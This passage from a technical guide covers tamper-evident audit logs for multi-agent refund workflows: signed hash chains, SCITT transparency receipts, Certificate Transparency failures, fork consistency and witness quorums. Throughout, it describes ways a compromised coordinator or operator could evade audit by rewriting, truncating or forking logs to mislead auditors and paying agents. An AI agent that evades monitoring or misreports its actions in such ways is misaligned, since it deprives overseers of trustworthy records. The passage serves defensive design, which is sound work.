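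Neither measure removes the names of Alice, Bob and Carol from the sender field, and employees have data protection rights too. The company could replace the names in the log with random identifiers and keep a separate list that links these to people. Deleting Carol's entry from the list would protect her privacy but destroy the evidence that the vote was hers, so the company has to decide how long it needs that evidence.

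Erasure requests also give a dishonest operator a pretext for removing an inconvenient letter. The coordinator should at least log each deletion, with the item's reference, the reason and the person who authorised it. Crosby and Wallach offer a stronger check for logs stored as trees. Each entry carries attributes, which could include an expiry date, and the software summarises them at every level of the tree. An operator can then delete expired entries and prove that no others are missing.

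CHAP covers only part of this. Its entries can hold hashes and references in place of the content, but Shahid and colleagues list a full design for encrypted entries, selective disclosure and redaction as future work, along with the conflict with Article 17. For now, each team has to solve these problems itself.

### Signed histories in Dapr

Dapr shows how a linked log works in general-purpose workflow software. Version 1.18, which Dapr (2026) released in June, added optional signing of workflow histories. A small program called a sidecar runs beside each application and holds a private key. Dapr's *Workflow history signing*, the documentation for the feature, describes what the sidecar does after each step of a workflow:

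1. It computes one hash over the new batch of events.
2. It combines this with the hash of the previous signature and signs the result.
3. It saves the events and the signature in a single transaction.

The sidecar checks the whole chain every time it loads the workflow. It recomputes the hashes from the stored bytes, looks for gaps, verifies the signatures, and confirms that the certificates were valid at the time and belonged to the right application. If a running workflow's history fails these checks, Dapr stops the workflow, marks it as tampered with, and leaves the altered data for investigators. A refund workflow with a forged approval in its history would stop before it reached the payment.

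When a separate application, such as one running the paying agent, returns a result, its sidecar also signs that result together with the task's identifier and a hash of the input and output. The receiving workflow rejects a result that doesn't match a task it scheduled. Someone who could write to the database couldn't simply insert a fake report of a payment.

These checks defend well against a thief who has the database password but not a sidecar's key. They do much less against the operator, who usually also runs the certificate authority that vouches for the sidecars' keys and so could issue a new certificate, rewrite the history and sign it again. Sajid, writing for Diagrid, which sells a managed service based on Dapr, argues that an auditor no longer has to take the operations team's word for the record, but that is true only if somebody else controls the keys or has kept an earlier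 head.

Signing is still a preview feature that Dapr leaves off by default, and the choice to sign or not is permanent for each workflow. A sidecar without signing can't load a signed history, which stops an attacker from switching the protection off. A sidecar with signing can't load an unsigned history, so a company has to let its old workflows finish before it turns the feature on. Dapr's release notes and documentation conflict on what happens if someone enables signing without the encrypted connections (mTLS) that supply the keys. According to the release notes, the sidecar won't start, but according to the documentation, it silently leaves the history unsigned. A team should test this before relying on signing.

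A log that nobody has altered can also fail the checks. Dapr's default root certificate lasts one year, and replacing it with one based on a new key makes the signatures on older workflows unverifiable. The documentation of *waxseal*, another hash-chain package for agents, describes a production system that added fields to its hash calculation without recording a version. Every old row then failed verification. Each entry should therefore include the version of the hashing rule used for it.

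### A chain without keys in halo-record

*halo-record* is simpler and uses no keys for its chain. A customer can therefore verify a vendor's file without asking for anything else, but anyone who can write to the file can also change it and recompute the hashes. To detect such changes, the package relies on a witness outside the operator's control, which periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. If the vendor deletes a record that the witness has already counted, the recomputed chain won't match the stored values. According to the documentation, a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the vendor's customers. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft proposal for a common log format, similarly requires a SHA-256 chain and makes signatures optional.

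The package also stores a hash and a redacted summary of the inputs to an agent's tools instead of the raw inputs. According to *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), the redaction searches for common formats of secrets and personal data, so it could miss an unusual account number. The hash of a short input such as "$120" would also need a salt to keep the input secret. Kuan told Zorz in August that adoption was at an early stage, mostly by engineers and security researchers trying the package out.

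The witness's count covers only records that existed when the witness last stored it. If the witness stores the count once an hour, the vendor can delete a record written after one count and re-seal the chain before the next. An action that the agent's software never recorded leaves no gap in the chain.

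## Obtaining receipts from an outside transparency service

One way to put a log head outside the operator's control is to register it with a transparency service, which engineers call anchoring. The service adds signed statements from many customers to an append-only log and returns a receipt for each one.

Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe how such a service should work in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9943 in June 2026. The architecture is called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. Its examples come from software supply chains, where a supplier might register the results of a security test. The service can register a statement without processing its content, so the same procedure works for log heads.

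### From signed statement to receipt

To register a head, the coordinator's software puts it in a statement and signs it. RFC 9943 requires COSE, a compact binary format for signed messages. The signed part must name an issuer, here the coordinator, and a subject, here the workspace. The service then takes five steps:

1. It authenticates whoever submits the statement, by a method of its own choice.
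2. It checks the issuer's signature and the required fields.
3. It applies its registration policy, which might accept heads only from a list of known coordinators.
4. It adds the statement to its log.
5. It returns a receipt, immediately or later.

The service can handle the last two steps for a whole batch of statements, but it must not release a receipt before its statement is in the log.

The service must also register its policy in the same log and apply the most recently registered version. Auditors must get enough information to repeat the checks, so they can later detect whether the service accepted a head signed with a key that the policy doesn't allow. But the RFC lets a service accept every properly signed statement from an authenticated customer, so a company should read the policy before it relies on the receipts.

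The coordinator can attach the receipt to its signed statement in a field that the signature doesn't cover, so the signature stays valid. To check the receipt, an auditor needs only the statement, the receipt and the service's public key, which should come from somewhere other than the coordinator. She can do the check offline, even if the service has since closed.

### Reading the RFC's example

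The RFC includes a sample receipt with a tree size of 8, a leaf index of 7 and three hashes. The tree size is the number of statements in the service's log when it issued the receipt. The index starts at zero, so statement 7 is the eighth and newest. If that statement contains the coordinator's head, the auditor checks it like this:

1. She hashes the statement and combines the result with the first hash in the receipt, which stands for statement 6.
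2. She combines that result with the second hash, which covers statements 4 and 5.
3. She combines that result with the third hash, which covers statements 0 to 3. This gives the head of the service's log.
4. She checks the service's signature on that head.

The receipt is an ordinary inclusion proof with a signature. It doesn't contain the service's head, so the auditor has to compute it. If anyone has changed the statement, she will get a different head and the signature check will fail.

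### What a receipt proves

A receipt proves that the service signed a log containing exactly this statement at this position. Because the service adds new statements at the end, the position also shows the order of registration, though not the order in which issuers signed their statements. For example, the coordinator could sign a head on Monday and submit it on Friday. Birkholz and colleagues warn against assuming that the two orders match unless the policy guarantees it.

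The service records when it registers each statement, but a receipt may not include that time. The sample receipt has no field for it. A company that wants to prove Carol's vote existed before a thief stole her key should choose a service that signs the registration time into its receipts.

Registration also doesn't show that a statement is true. The service would register the head of a log that contains a forged vote, because it receives only a correctly signed hash. An operator can also decline to register an inconvenient statement. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise recipients to reject statements that have no receipt from a service they trust. The company can agree with its auditor on a schedule for registering log heads, so that the auditor will notice if the 10:20 head is missing.

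The service may not compare one head with the next. Suppose the coordinator registers a head at 10:00, deletes an old vote, and registers the head of the altered log at 10:10. Both statements have valid signatures, so both can get receipts. RFC 9943 lets a service's policy examine the content of a statement, so the service could require proof that each head extends the last one. If it doesn't, the auditor has to ask the coordinator for a consistency proof between the two heads. All heads from a workspace should also name the same subject, or the operator could keep a second series under another name.

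A transparency service can also misbehave by showing different logs to different people. No single receipt can rule this out (see "Catching a service that shows different histories to different parties").

### How CHAP uses receipts

CHAP's audit profile, audit-scitt, represents selected log entries as SCITT statements and links them to receipts. In a hash-linked log, registering one entry also covers all the earlier ones. Shahid and colleagues report that both of Brightbeam's implementations support the profile's three methods. But in version 0.2, the test cases for anchoring were still "work in progress". A team using that version should run its own anchoring tests, for example by changing an old entry in a copy of the log and confirming that verification fails.

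Shahid and colleagues put receipts last in their six-stage plan for adopting CHAP. The set of profiles they suggest for regulated approvals includes receipts and participant signatures, while the set for customer support includes neither. The refund workflow is customer support, but it pays out money based on recorded votes, so the set for regulated approvals suits it better.

Who runs the service matters more than which software it uses. An operator who controls both the coordinator and the transparency service can rewrite both logs and issue new receipts. To defend against a compromised coordinator, Shahid and colleagues call for an externally operated service with witnesses that the coordinator's operator doesn't control.

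CHAP messages are in JSON, so Carol's signed vote has to go inside a COSE statement, which has its own signature. RFC 9943 requires the service to check the outer signature but doesn't require it to check Carol's. A coordinator that signs the outer statement could therefore obtain a receipt for a vote on which Carol's signature is forged. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) addresses the same problem in a related format. It requires the service to check both signatures and to refuse registration if it can't find the inner signer's key. With CHAP, the auditor should check Carol's signature herself and treat the receipt only as evidence that the message was in the service's log.

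### The record of Certificate Transparency

SCITT is new, but Certificate Transparency, which uses the same idea for websites, has a long record. A browser relies on a certificate to confirm that it has reached the real site. Certificate authorities, the companies that issue certificates, submit them to public logs, and website owners watch the logs for certificates they didn't request. Andrew Ayer credits the system with exposing several untrustworthy authorities in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021). Use of the logs is still expanding. DigiCert (2026) announced that from 1 June it would log all its public website certificates, including those it issues for tests.

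A CT log's first reply is weaker than a SCITT receipt. The log can immediately return a signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed period, conventionally 24 hours (Let's Encrypt, 2025). This lets an authority issue a certificate without waiting for the log to update its tree, but the log may fail to include it. A 2025 presentation published by Transparency.dev lists a case from 2024 in which database corruption kept a promised entry out of a log. In the refund case, an agent that paid relying on such a promise might have no registered evidence a day later.

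The best-documented failure came from a single flipped bit in Yeti 2022, a DigiCert log. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitoring software downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 entries and computed a head that didn't match the one the log had signed. Ayer traced the fault to one entry's hash. He flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn and found the single change that reproduced the signed head.

DigiCert couldn't repair the log because it had already signed the wrong head, and finding a certificate to match the wrong hash would have meant breaking SHA-256. According to *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (2021), Chrome's team stopped relying on the log but saw no evidence that DigiCert was at fault. Websites kept working because browsers required promises from several logs. Ayer counts seven earlier log failures, none of which affected web users.

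Other failures had more ordinary causes. The presentation lists conflicting signed heads in 2016, after an operator reused a log's key for a test log, and in 2020, after an operator connected a test log to a production system. In 2023, three logs were out of service for weeks. Specialists made these errors even though outsiders constantly check their work, so a company running its own service for the first time should expect similar problems.

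DigiCert's logs had further trouble in 2025. In April, *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues* (Blevins, 2025) reported database timeouts and a pause on new entries. The pause didn't help enough, so DigiCert decided to stop most reads from the log too. In July, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) announced the log's retirement after "unrecoverable errors". Certificates that already contained the log's promises remained valid in Chrome as long as they also had one from a log that Chrome had not retired.

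New logs can fail before anyone depends on them. *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* (Valenta, 2025) reports that Chrome's team found missing data in one of Cloudflare's new Raio logs, and that Cloudflare withdrew its request for Chrome to accept any of them. Planned closures also need care. In January 2026, the operators of the log Tuscolo2025h2 shut it down on schedule and published an archive, but Chrome still listed the log as usable (*Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, 2026).

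A company that anchors its log should therefore plan for the service to fail. If it keeps its signed heads as well as the receipts, it can register the heads again elsewhere, though the new receipts will prove only the date of the new registration. It may also need to register them again if the service's key is stolen. RFC 9943 lets a service roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts with a new key, which removes later statements from the log.

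Certificate Transparency (CT) works because browsers reject certificates that lack enough signed promises of logging, and because outsiders constantly check the public logs. A refund workflow has neither safeguard unless the company arranges it. The paying agent or the auditor must refuse orders that lack a receipt, and somebody must check the service's log.

### Choosing what to register and when

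A support desk that handles 200 refunds a day, with 15 log entries each, would register 3,000 statements a day if it sent every entry, or 48 in an eight-hour day if it sent only a head every ten minutes. Registering every entry gives each one a proof that an auditor can check without the coordinator's log. With heads alone, the auditor also needs the coordinator to supply the hashes that connect an entry to a head, and a dishonest operator may refuse.

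The longer the interval between heads, the more of the log an operator can rewrite without contradicting a receipt. At 20 messages a second, a ten-minute interval leaves up to 20 × 600 = 12,000 entries unprotected, enough for 800 refunds.

| Time between heads | Maximum exposed entries at 20 messages a second | Maximum exposed entries at the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 200 | About 1 |
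| 1 minute | 1,200 | About 6 |
| 10 minutes | 12,000 | About 63 |
| 1 hour | 72,000 | 375 |

These figures assume that the service registers each head instantly. If it takes 30 seconds, the busy workspace has another 600 exposed entries, and a two-hour outage adds 144,000. Participants who sign or save later heads reduce the exposure. A shorter interval adds little work when the company registers only heads, since one head a minute comes to 1,440 registrations a day. For most workflows, a head every minute is a better starting point than one every ten minutes.

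Any interval is too long for an order that the paying agent carries out within seconds. If the company wants outside evidence before the agent pays, the coordinator has to register the order immediately and the agent has to wait for the receipt. The operator then can't delete the votes behind a payment without contradicting a receipt that the agent holds. However, a failure at the service stops payments. CT has the same weakness, since certificate authorities need signatures from several logs before they can issue a certificate, which Feisty Duck, a publisher that covers web security, calls a bottleneck. The company could require a receipt in advance only for credits above $100 and rely on the regular heads for the rest.

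A statement can also have receipts from several services. This helps if one of them closes or loses its key, but the effect on availability depends on how many receipts the paying agent needs before it pays. According to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), Chrome expects CT logs to be available 99% of the time, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year. If two services each meet that figure and fail independently, an agent that needs both receipts is unable to pay during about 174 hours of the year, compared with less than one hour if either receipt is enough. A sensible rule is to pay after one receipt and collect the other later.

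The company must also decide what to reveal to the service. RFC 9943 allows the issuer to sign a hash instead of large or sensitive content. If the content is short or predictable, such as a dollar amount, the hash needs to be salted. A service that receives only a hash can't check the content against its policy. It still receives the issuer, the subject and the timing, so registering every entry would reveal roughly how many refunds the company handles and when. Sending heads on a fixed schedule reveals much less. The subject should be a workspace identifier and never a customer's name, because the service may be unable to delete it later.

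### Other documents that say "receipt"

In RFC 9943, a receipt comes from the log, but several 2026 proposals for AI agents use the word for a different kind of evidence. In drafts by Toraman, Farley and Sahu, a receipt is a record of an action or decision, signed by software on the agent's side. Here, such a record is called an action record. For example, the paying agent's software might sign the action record "paid $120". The record becomes harder to replace once a transparency service has issued a receipt for it.

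The three drafts, all from August 2026, are Toraman's, Farley's *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, and Sahu's *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*.

| Draft | What the action record contains | Use of an outside log | Intended status | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toraman | An agent's action and the decision on it | Optional, through SCITT | Standards track | 16 February 2027 |
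| Farley | A policy decision, such as "allow" or "deny" | Optional | Informational | 2 March 2027 |
| Sahu | An attempted action and whether it succeeded | Optional, and never needed for the basic check | Informational | 17 February 2027 |

These are individual Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit one, and each expires after at most six months unless its author replaces it. The IETF has not adopted them as standards, and "standards track" in Toraman's draft is the status its author hopes it will reach.

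The records differ in what they show about a payment. Farley warns that "allow" means only that the policy permitted an action, so an "allow" record for the $120 credit doesn't show that the agent paid it. Sahu's format has a field for success, but the time comes from the signer's own clock. Toraman's format can name the person who approved an action, but the name is just text that the issuer signed. A record that names Carol is valid even if she has never held a key, so her own signed vote is much better evidence of her approval.

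All three formats can link records in a hash chain, and all three authors acknowledge that the chain alone doesn't reveal truncation. Sahu nevertheless leaves outside services optional because some intended users work on networks with no outside connection. By contrast, a draft by Marques on the IETF's site, which builds on Farley's format, requires at least one outside timestamp.

Sahu computes each link from the exact bytes of the previous record, so programs don't need to agree on a canonical form, but reformatting the file breaks the chain. Farley and Toraman compute each link from the record's canonical form, so the chain survives reformatting, but every implementation must follow the same rules.

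Practical experience with outside logs is still limited. Farley reports a proof of concept with Rekor, a public transparency log from the software-signing project Sigstore. Toraman reports no published demonstration with an outside service. The draft's reference software doesn't yet add the issuer and subject fields that RFC 9943 requires, so a service may reject its records. Commercial macOS software already uses Sahu's format, and four programs can verify records in that format offline.

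Other drafts don't agree on terms either. Emirdag's *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, published on the IETF's site in April 2026, uses "evidence receipt" for the log's proof, which comes from a custodian independent of the agent's operator. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) doesn't use "receipt" for the agent's side and calls a signed decision made before an action a "permit".

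A buyer whose supplier promises "signed receipts" should ask whose key signs them. If the supplier signs them itself, the buyer should also ask for a transparency service's receipt for the latest record in the chain, and keep a copy.

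## Catching a service that shows different histories to different parties

A receipt proves that a statement is in a log, but not that the service keeps only one log. A coordinator can equivocate by giving different readers logs that are internally consistent but conflict with each other.

Suppose a retailer wants its auditor to see a generous credit that it never pays. Bob and Carol both vote yes on the $120 credit, but the coordinator leaves Carol's vote out of the paying agent's log.

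| Entry | The auditor's log | The paying agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Bob votes yes | Bob votes yes |
| 2022 | Carol votes yes | The coordinator closes the vote as rejected, with one yes out of the two needed |
| 2023 | The coordinator closes the vote as approved | The next customer's case begins |
| 2024 | The coordinator tells the paying agent to issue $120 | The next case continues |

The paying agent never receives the order, so the customer gets nothing. The auditor sees an order with no transaction number yet, which looks like an ordinary delay. The coordinator hasn't forged any participant's message, so every signature is valid. The hashes link up in both logs, and each new head extends the last one the same reader received.

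Receipts don't help if the coordinator issues them, because it can keep a separate tree for each log and sign valid receipts from both. Witnesses run by the retailer wouldn't help either, since they could sign both tree heads. Shahid and colleagues therefore ask for independent witnesses.

An outside transparency service can also show different histories to different parties. Birkholz and colleagues let each service choose how to protect its log, for example with trusted hardware or a consensus protocol. They expect any auditor with read access to pinpoint an inconsistency, but an auditor who only ever receives one of two conflicting versions of the log can't detect the conflict.

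### Fork consistency

The theory comes from research on file storage. *Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage* (Mazières and Shasha, 2002) asked what users can rely on when they share files through a server that may misbehave. It is impossible to guarantee that users will notice any misbehaviour immediately, so Mazières and Shasha proved a weaker guarantee called fork consistency. Under this guarantee, if the server hides even one user's change from another, it can never again show either of them the other's later changes without being detected.

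In *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004) built a file system with this guarantee. They explain it with a simplified version in which the server keeps a list of every operation. Before a user reads or changes a file, the user's software downloads the list, checks the signatures and confirms that the user's last operation is there. The software then adds the new operation and signs the whole list.

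In the refund case, Carol would sign a history that contains her vote, and the paying agent would sign one without it. If the coordinator later passed the agent's next message to Carol, her software would detect that the agent's signed history lacked her vote. To avoid detection, the coordinator would have to keep each one's messages from the other in every later case.

Signing complete histories takes too much bandwidth, so the real SUNDR has each user sign a short list of version numbers, one per user. Suppose Carol and the agent both start at version 1. Carol votes and signs "Carol 2, agent 1". The agent hasn't seen her vote, so it signs "Carol 1, agent 2". If the server is honest, every number in a later list is at least as high as in an earlier one. Here each list has one number higher than the other's, so neither can be the later one, and the history must have forked.

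The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash. Users must also be able to verify one another's keys and remember their own last operation. The guarantee covers only honest users, because a server with a user's stolen key can sign as that user in both histories.

One attack remains undetectable. If Carol votes and goes offline, the coordinator can discard her vote, and the agent can't tell whether she voted. Li and colleagues argue that no system can rule this out unless some trusted party is online. Cachin, shelat and Shraer call fork consistency "fork-linearizability" in *Efficient Fork-Linearizable Access to Untrusted Shared Memory*.

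A CHAP log has this property only if each participant's signature covers the log head they last saw, and recipients check that this head belongs to their own log. If the coordinator adds all the links itself, the agent's signed messages don't refer to any history. The coordinator can then copy those messages into both logs, and the auditor and the agent can keep seeing each other's messages without noticing the missing vote.

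### PeerReview's witnesses

Fork consistency reveals conflicting histories, but not whether the coordinator followed its rules. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed a system that checks both. It assigns each machine a group of witnesses, who read its whole log. Witnesses for today's transparency logs see only the heads. Applied to a coordinator, PeerReview works like this:

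1. The coordinator attaches a signed log head to every message and acknowledgement it sends.
2. The recipients forward these heads to the coordinator's witnesses.
3. Each witness regularly requests the entries between the earliest and latest heads, and checks that all the heads fit into one chain.
4. The witness runs the logged inputs through its own copy of the coordinator's software and compares the results with the log.

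The third step would expose the retailer, because the auditor's and the agent's heads don't fit into one chain. The fourth would expose a coordinator that applied a limit of $1,000 instead of $100. In both cases, the signed heads and log entries are evidence that anyone can check. If the coordinator doesn't respond, the witnesses can only suspect it, since the network may be slow. They drop the suspicion once it answers.

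Haeberlen and colleagues prove two guarantees. If a machine breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct machine, every correct machine will eventually have proof against the culprit or an accomplice, or suspect one of them permanently. And no correct machine will ever prove a fault against another correct machine or suspect it forever. These guarantees rest on six assumptions:

| Assumption | How it applies to the refund workflow |
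|---|---|
| The software always gives the same output for the same inputs | A fixed-rule coordinator qualifies if it logs its clock readings and policy versions; a bot that runs on a language model usually doesn't |
| Messages arrive if the sender repeats them often enough | An operator who controls the network could block them |
| The hash function is secure | SHA-256 meets this today |
| Each machine has one identity and a key that nobody else can use | Someone other than the coordinator must vouch for the keys |
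| Witnesses have a reference copy of the software and can start it from a saved state | The company must share the coordinator's code and policies |
| The machine or at least one of its witnesses is correct | At least one witness must be honest and working even if the coordinator isn't |

Replaying the log shows whether the coordinator followed its program, but it doesn't show whether the program is sensible or its inputs are true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. They also consider accountability insufficient for faults whose effects can't be reversed, such as a cash machine paying out money.

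If PeerReview must detect every fault, its message traffic grows with the square of the number of machines, which limited it to systems of a few hundred. That matters little when there is only one coordinator to watch. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because the witnesses read everything in the log. The company's auditor could be a witness, but an outside volunteer probably shouldn't.

### Comparing heads directly

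The easiest remedy is for participants to compare their signed heads over a channel the coordinator doesn't control. If the auditor and the paying agent have different signed heads for entry 2022, the coordinator must have signed two versions of the log. If their heads are for different entries, they can ask the coordinator for a consistency proof, which it can't produce for conflicting logs. An auditor with the full log can instead compute the earlier head herself. The comparison proves that the log forked but not why, since two honest copies of a coordinator that lost contact with each other would leave the same evidence.

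The programming language Go records hashes of published packages in a public log called the checksum database. When someone downloads a package that is new to their project, the go command checks it against the database. Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor* lets users upload the latest head their copy of Go received and see whether it is consistent with the log that Source Spotter has checked. In February 2026, that log had more than 50 million entries.

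These uploads are voluntary, so an attack on a user who never uploads a head could go unnoticed. A refund workflow can automate the comparison by having every participant's software send its latest head to the auditor once a minute, so that a fork is normally detected within about a minute. The company's own email is a poor channel for sending heads if the coordinator's administrators also run the mail server.

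Li and colleagues suggest a "time stamp box", a trusted machine that updates one file every five seconds. Users who see its latest update know that they shared the same history until at most five seconds ago. In CHAP, the auditor could run a small program that regularly signs the current head and submits it as a message. If the log forks, these messages can continue in only one branch, and readers of the other branch will notice that the messages have stopped. At five-second intervals, the program would add 5,760 entries in an eight-hour day, almost twice the support desk's 3,000. At one-minute intervals, it would add 480 over the same day.

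### How many witness signatures are enough

The paying agent can't ask every other party for its head before each payment, but witness signatures let it check a head by itself. A witness stores the last head it signed and signs a new one only after it receives a valid consistency proof. An honest witness that has signed a head with Carol's vote will therefore refuse to sign a later head from the log that omits the vote.

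Suppose there are n witnesses, f of them dishonest, and readers accept a head with t signatures. An honest witness signs at most one of two conflicting heads, so the honest witnesses contribute at most n − f signatures to the two heads combined. A dishonest witness can sign both, so the dishonest witnesses contribute at most 2f. The total is at most (n − f) + 2f = n + f. Readers accept both heads only if the heads have at least 2t signatures between them, which is impossible if 2t > n + f.

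With five witnesses and one of them dishonest, n + f = 6. Three signatures are too few, because 2 × 3 is not greater than 6. The coordinator can show each of two conflicting heads to a different pair of honest witnesses and have the dishonest one sign both. Four signatures are enough, because 2 × 4 = 8. If one witness is missing, the other four can still sign and the system keeps running. But if the dishonest witness refuses to sign while an honest one is offline, no new head can get enough signatures.

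| Witnesses | Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses it can withstand | Witnesses that can be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| 15 | 11 | 6 | 4 |

Dishonest witnesses may refuse to sign instead of signing both heads. To keep running in that case, the system also needs t to be at most n − f. Both conditions can hold only if n > 3f, so the system needs at least four witnesses to withstand either behaviour from one of them. Niels Möller reached the same conclusion on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that runs transparency logs for signatures.

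In a January 2025 exchange on that list, Dahlberg (2025) proposed requiring 8 signatures from 15 witnesses. Möller pointed out that an attacker who controlled the log and one witness could get two conflicting heads accepted, each signed by seven honest witnesses and the dishonest one. He still thought the rule was a reasonable start. The easiest way to attack these witnesses was probably through their software updates, which could compromise all 15 as easily as one. The formula is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of f, and witnesses that share software or an operator can fail together.

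All readers must also use the same list of witnesses. If the auditor relies on one group and the paying agent on another, the coordinator can show each group a different log. A new witness has no earlier head to compare with, so its first signature doesn't show whether the log was consistent before that point.

A coordinator can also mislead an auditor without creating two conflicting logs. Sigsum (2021) describes an attack in which the log keeps giving a monitor an old head while other readers receive newer ones. Because the old head is a genuine earlier state of the log, an outsider can't prove that the log or the witnesses did anything wrong. The paying agent might act on a forged order that the auditor sees days later or not at all. Sigsum proposes putting a time in each head and having witnesses check that it is roughly right. The auditor's software can then raise an alarm if the newest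 head it receives is, say, more than ten minutes old.

### Witnesses in practice

Witnessing works technically, but few services are ready for production. Browsers don't require witness signatures on Certificate Transparency logs, though new certificate designs could change that. *Sunlight v0.5.0, and a recruitment drive* (Valsorda, July 2025) announced an experimental witness in Sunlight, a program for running Certificate Transparency logs. Valsorda expected the witness to be useful for other transparency logs and for future designs such as Merkle Tree Certificates.

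Witnesses have been used more with other public logs. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a network called OmniWitness monitored Go's checksum database, Sigstore, Sigsum and several other logs. Google's TrustFabric team, which developed OmniWitness, then built a dedicated device called the ArmoredWitness, and custodians around the world run 15 of them. Transparency.dev still counts the whole network as a single "reputational unit", because TrustFabric developed every device.

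In 2026, three organisations offered witnesses that other logs could use, but none had a production service:

- Google ran development and staging witnesses and was still preparing one for production. (Staging is the last stage of testing before production.)
- IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness and a staging witness, both run on a best-effort basis, and a production witness with no launch date.
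- Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its witness runs development software and has "decent odds of encountering bugs".

To protect against one dishonest operator among these three, a reader would need all three signatures, since 2t must exceed 4. An outage at any one of them would then stop the reader from accepting new heads. Google and IPng Networks both run witness software from the OmniWitness family, so one bug could affect two of the three.

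Capacity is less of a problem. IPng Networks limits its staging witness to 100 requests a second, enough for 6,000 workspaces that each send one head a minute.

Witness signatures are no use if the reader's software doesn't check that the entry it received is in the signed log. BellSoft's *CVE-2026-56864* (2026) describes a flaw in the way Go used its checksum database. A malicious database working with a malicious download server could deliver a package that wasn't in the log, so examining the log wouldn't have revealed the attack. The paying agent must likewise check an inclusion proof for the order itself, because a log head can carry four valid witness signatures even if the order isn't in the log.

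### Finding witnesses for a private log

A company can get its log witnessed without publishing it. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, an Internet-Draft from August (Mih, 2026), describes a design in which the company keeps the entries and sends out only signed heads. The heads reveal how many entries the log has and how often the company publishes a head. A company that wants to hide the number of refunds can pad the log with dummy entries.

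Each witness must check that a new head extends the last one it accepted. If the check fails, the witness must refuse to sign and treat the failure as evidence of tampering, not as an error to retry. The company must also announce the maximum time between heads.

The log should be a Merkle tree. With a hash chain like CHAP's, a witness would have to receive every entry since the last head, including any customer data in those entries.

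The harder problem is finding enough organisations that are independent of the operator. Public witnesses accept logs by request, but a company can't yet rely on them for payments. It could instead ask its audit firm, its insurer or a business partner, such as the logistics firm that inspects damaged goods. Two companies could also witness each other's logs with little effort, since a witness only has to store the latest head of each log. A partner that depends on the retailer for most of its income may not be independent enough, and five witnesses run by one contractor should count as one.

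A company that finds only two outside witnesses can require signatures from both. That prevents a split even if one witness is dishonest, but an outage at either one stops participants from accepting new heads. A company with only one witness should also have participants compare heads, because that witness, if dishonest, could sign both logs.

Even good witnesses don't read the entries. They can force the retailer to show everyone the same log, but the retailer could still leave Carol's vote out of it. Outsiders can check a public log for such problems, but only Carol, the other participants and the auditor can check this one. Mih also warns that witnesses can't prove that a log is the company's only one, so the auditor and the paying agent need to agree in advance on which log identity they will accept.

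## Choosing between detecting misconduct and preventing it

If a compromised coordinator sends a false payment order, the paying agent can stop the payment by checking the signed votes. Linked logs, receipts and witnesses mostly help the company prove afterwards that the order was false. By then, somebody may have already withdrawn the money from the receiving account.

### How much can go missing

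A simple rule gives the most a company can lose before it reacts:

exposure = payments per minute × largest payment × minutes until the payments stop

At two payments a minute, the rule gives these figures:

| Largest payment | Time until the payments stop | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 day (1,440 minutes) | $1,440,000 |
| $100 | 1 day | $288,000 |
| $500 | 10 minutes | $10,000 |
| $100 | 10 minutes | $2,000 |

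The time runs until somebody compares the records and shuts off the payments, so registering a log head every minute doesn't reduce it to a minute. If the comparison takes 10 minutes and the engineer on call needs another 50 to disable the payment tool, the last figure rises to $12,000.

A thief can split a large payment into several small ones, so the payment tool also has to limit the rate or the daily total of payments. With a daily limit of $15,000, the company can't lose more than $15,000 a day even if nobody notices the theft. These limits must be set in the payment tool or at the bank, where the coordinator's administrators can't change them.

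Enforcing a daily total takes care when payments overlap. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) gives a rule for an airline whose agent books hotel rooms after a disruption. Before accepting an offer, the airline reserves the most it could cost, including cancellation charges. It accepts only if the money already committed, the money reserved and the new amount together fit the budget. For example, with a budget of 200,000 UAE dirhams (AED), bookings of AED 72,000 and AED 58,000 leave AED 70,000, so a third for AED 52,000 fits.

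The check and the reservation must happen in a single transaction, or the checks for two simultaneous bookings could both show the same AED 70,000 as available. If a hotel doesn't answer in time, the airline keeps the money reserved, because a confirmation may still be on its way. When Eberhardt and Habiba changed a small model of the system to release the money at the deadline, a confirmed booking could lose its funding. A payment tool should likewise count a refund as spent until the bank reports that the refund failed.

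Delaying payments can give the company time to detect a theft before it succeeds. If the tool holds every payment for 15 minutes and the company reliably finds and cancels false orders within 10, the thief gets nothing. Honest customers also wait 15 minutes longer, which hardly matters for a refund but could be serious for an emergency purchase.

The rule fails when the harm has no maximum monetary value. If the coordinator leaks a medical file, detecting the leak within ten minutes doesn't make the file private again.

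### Punishment as a deterrent

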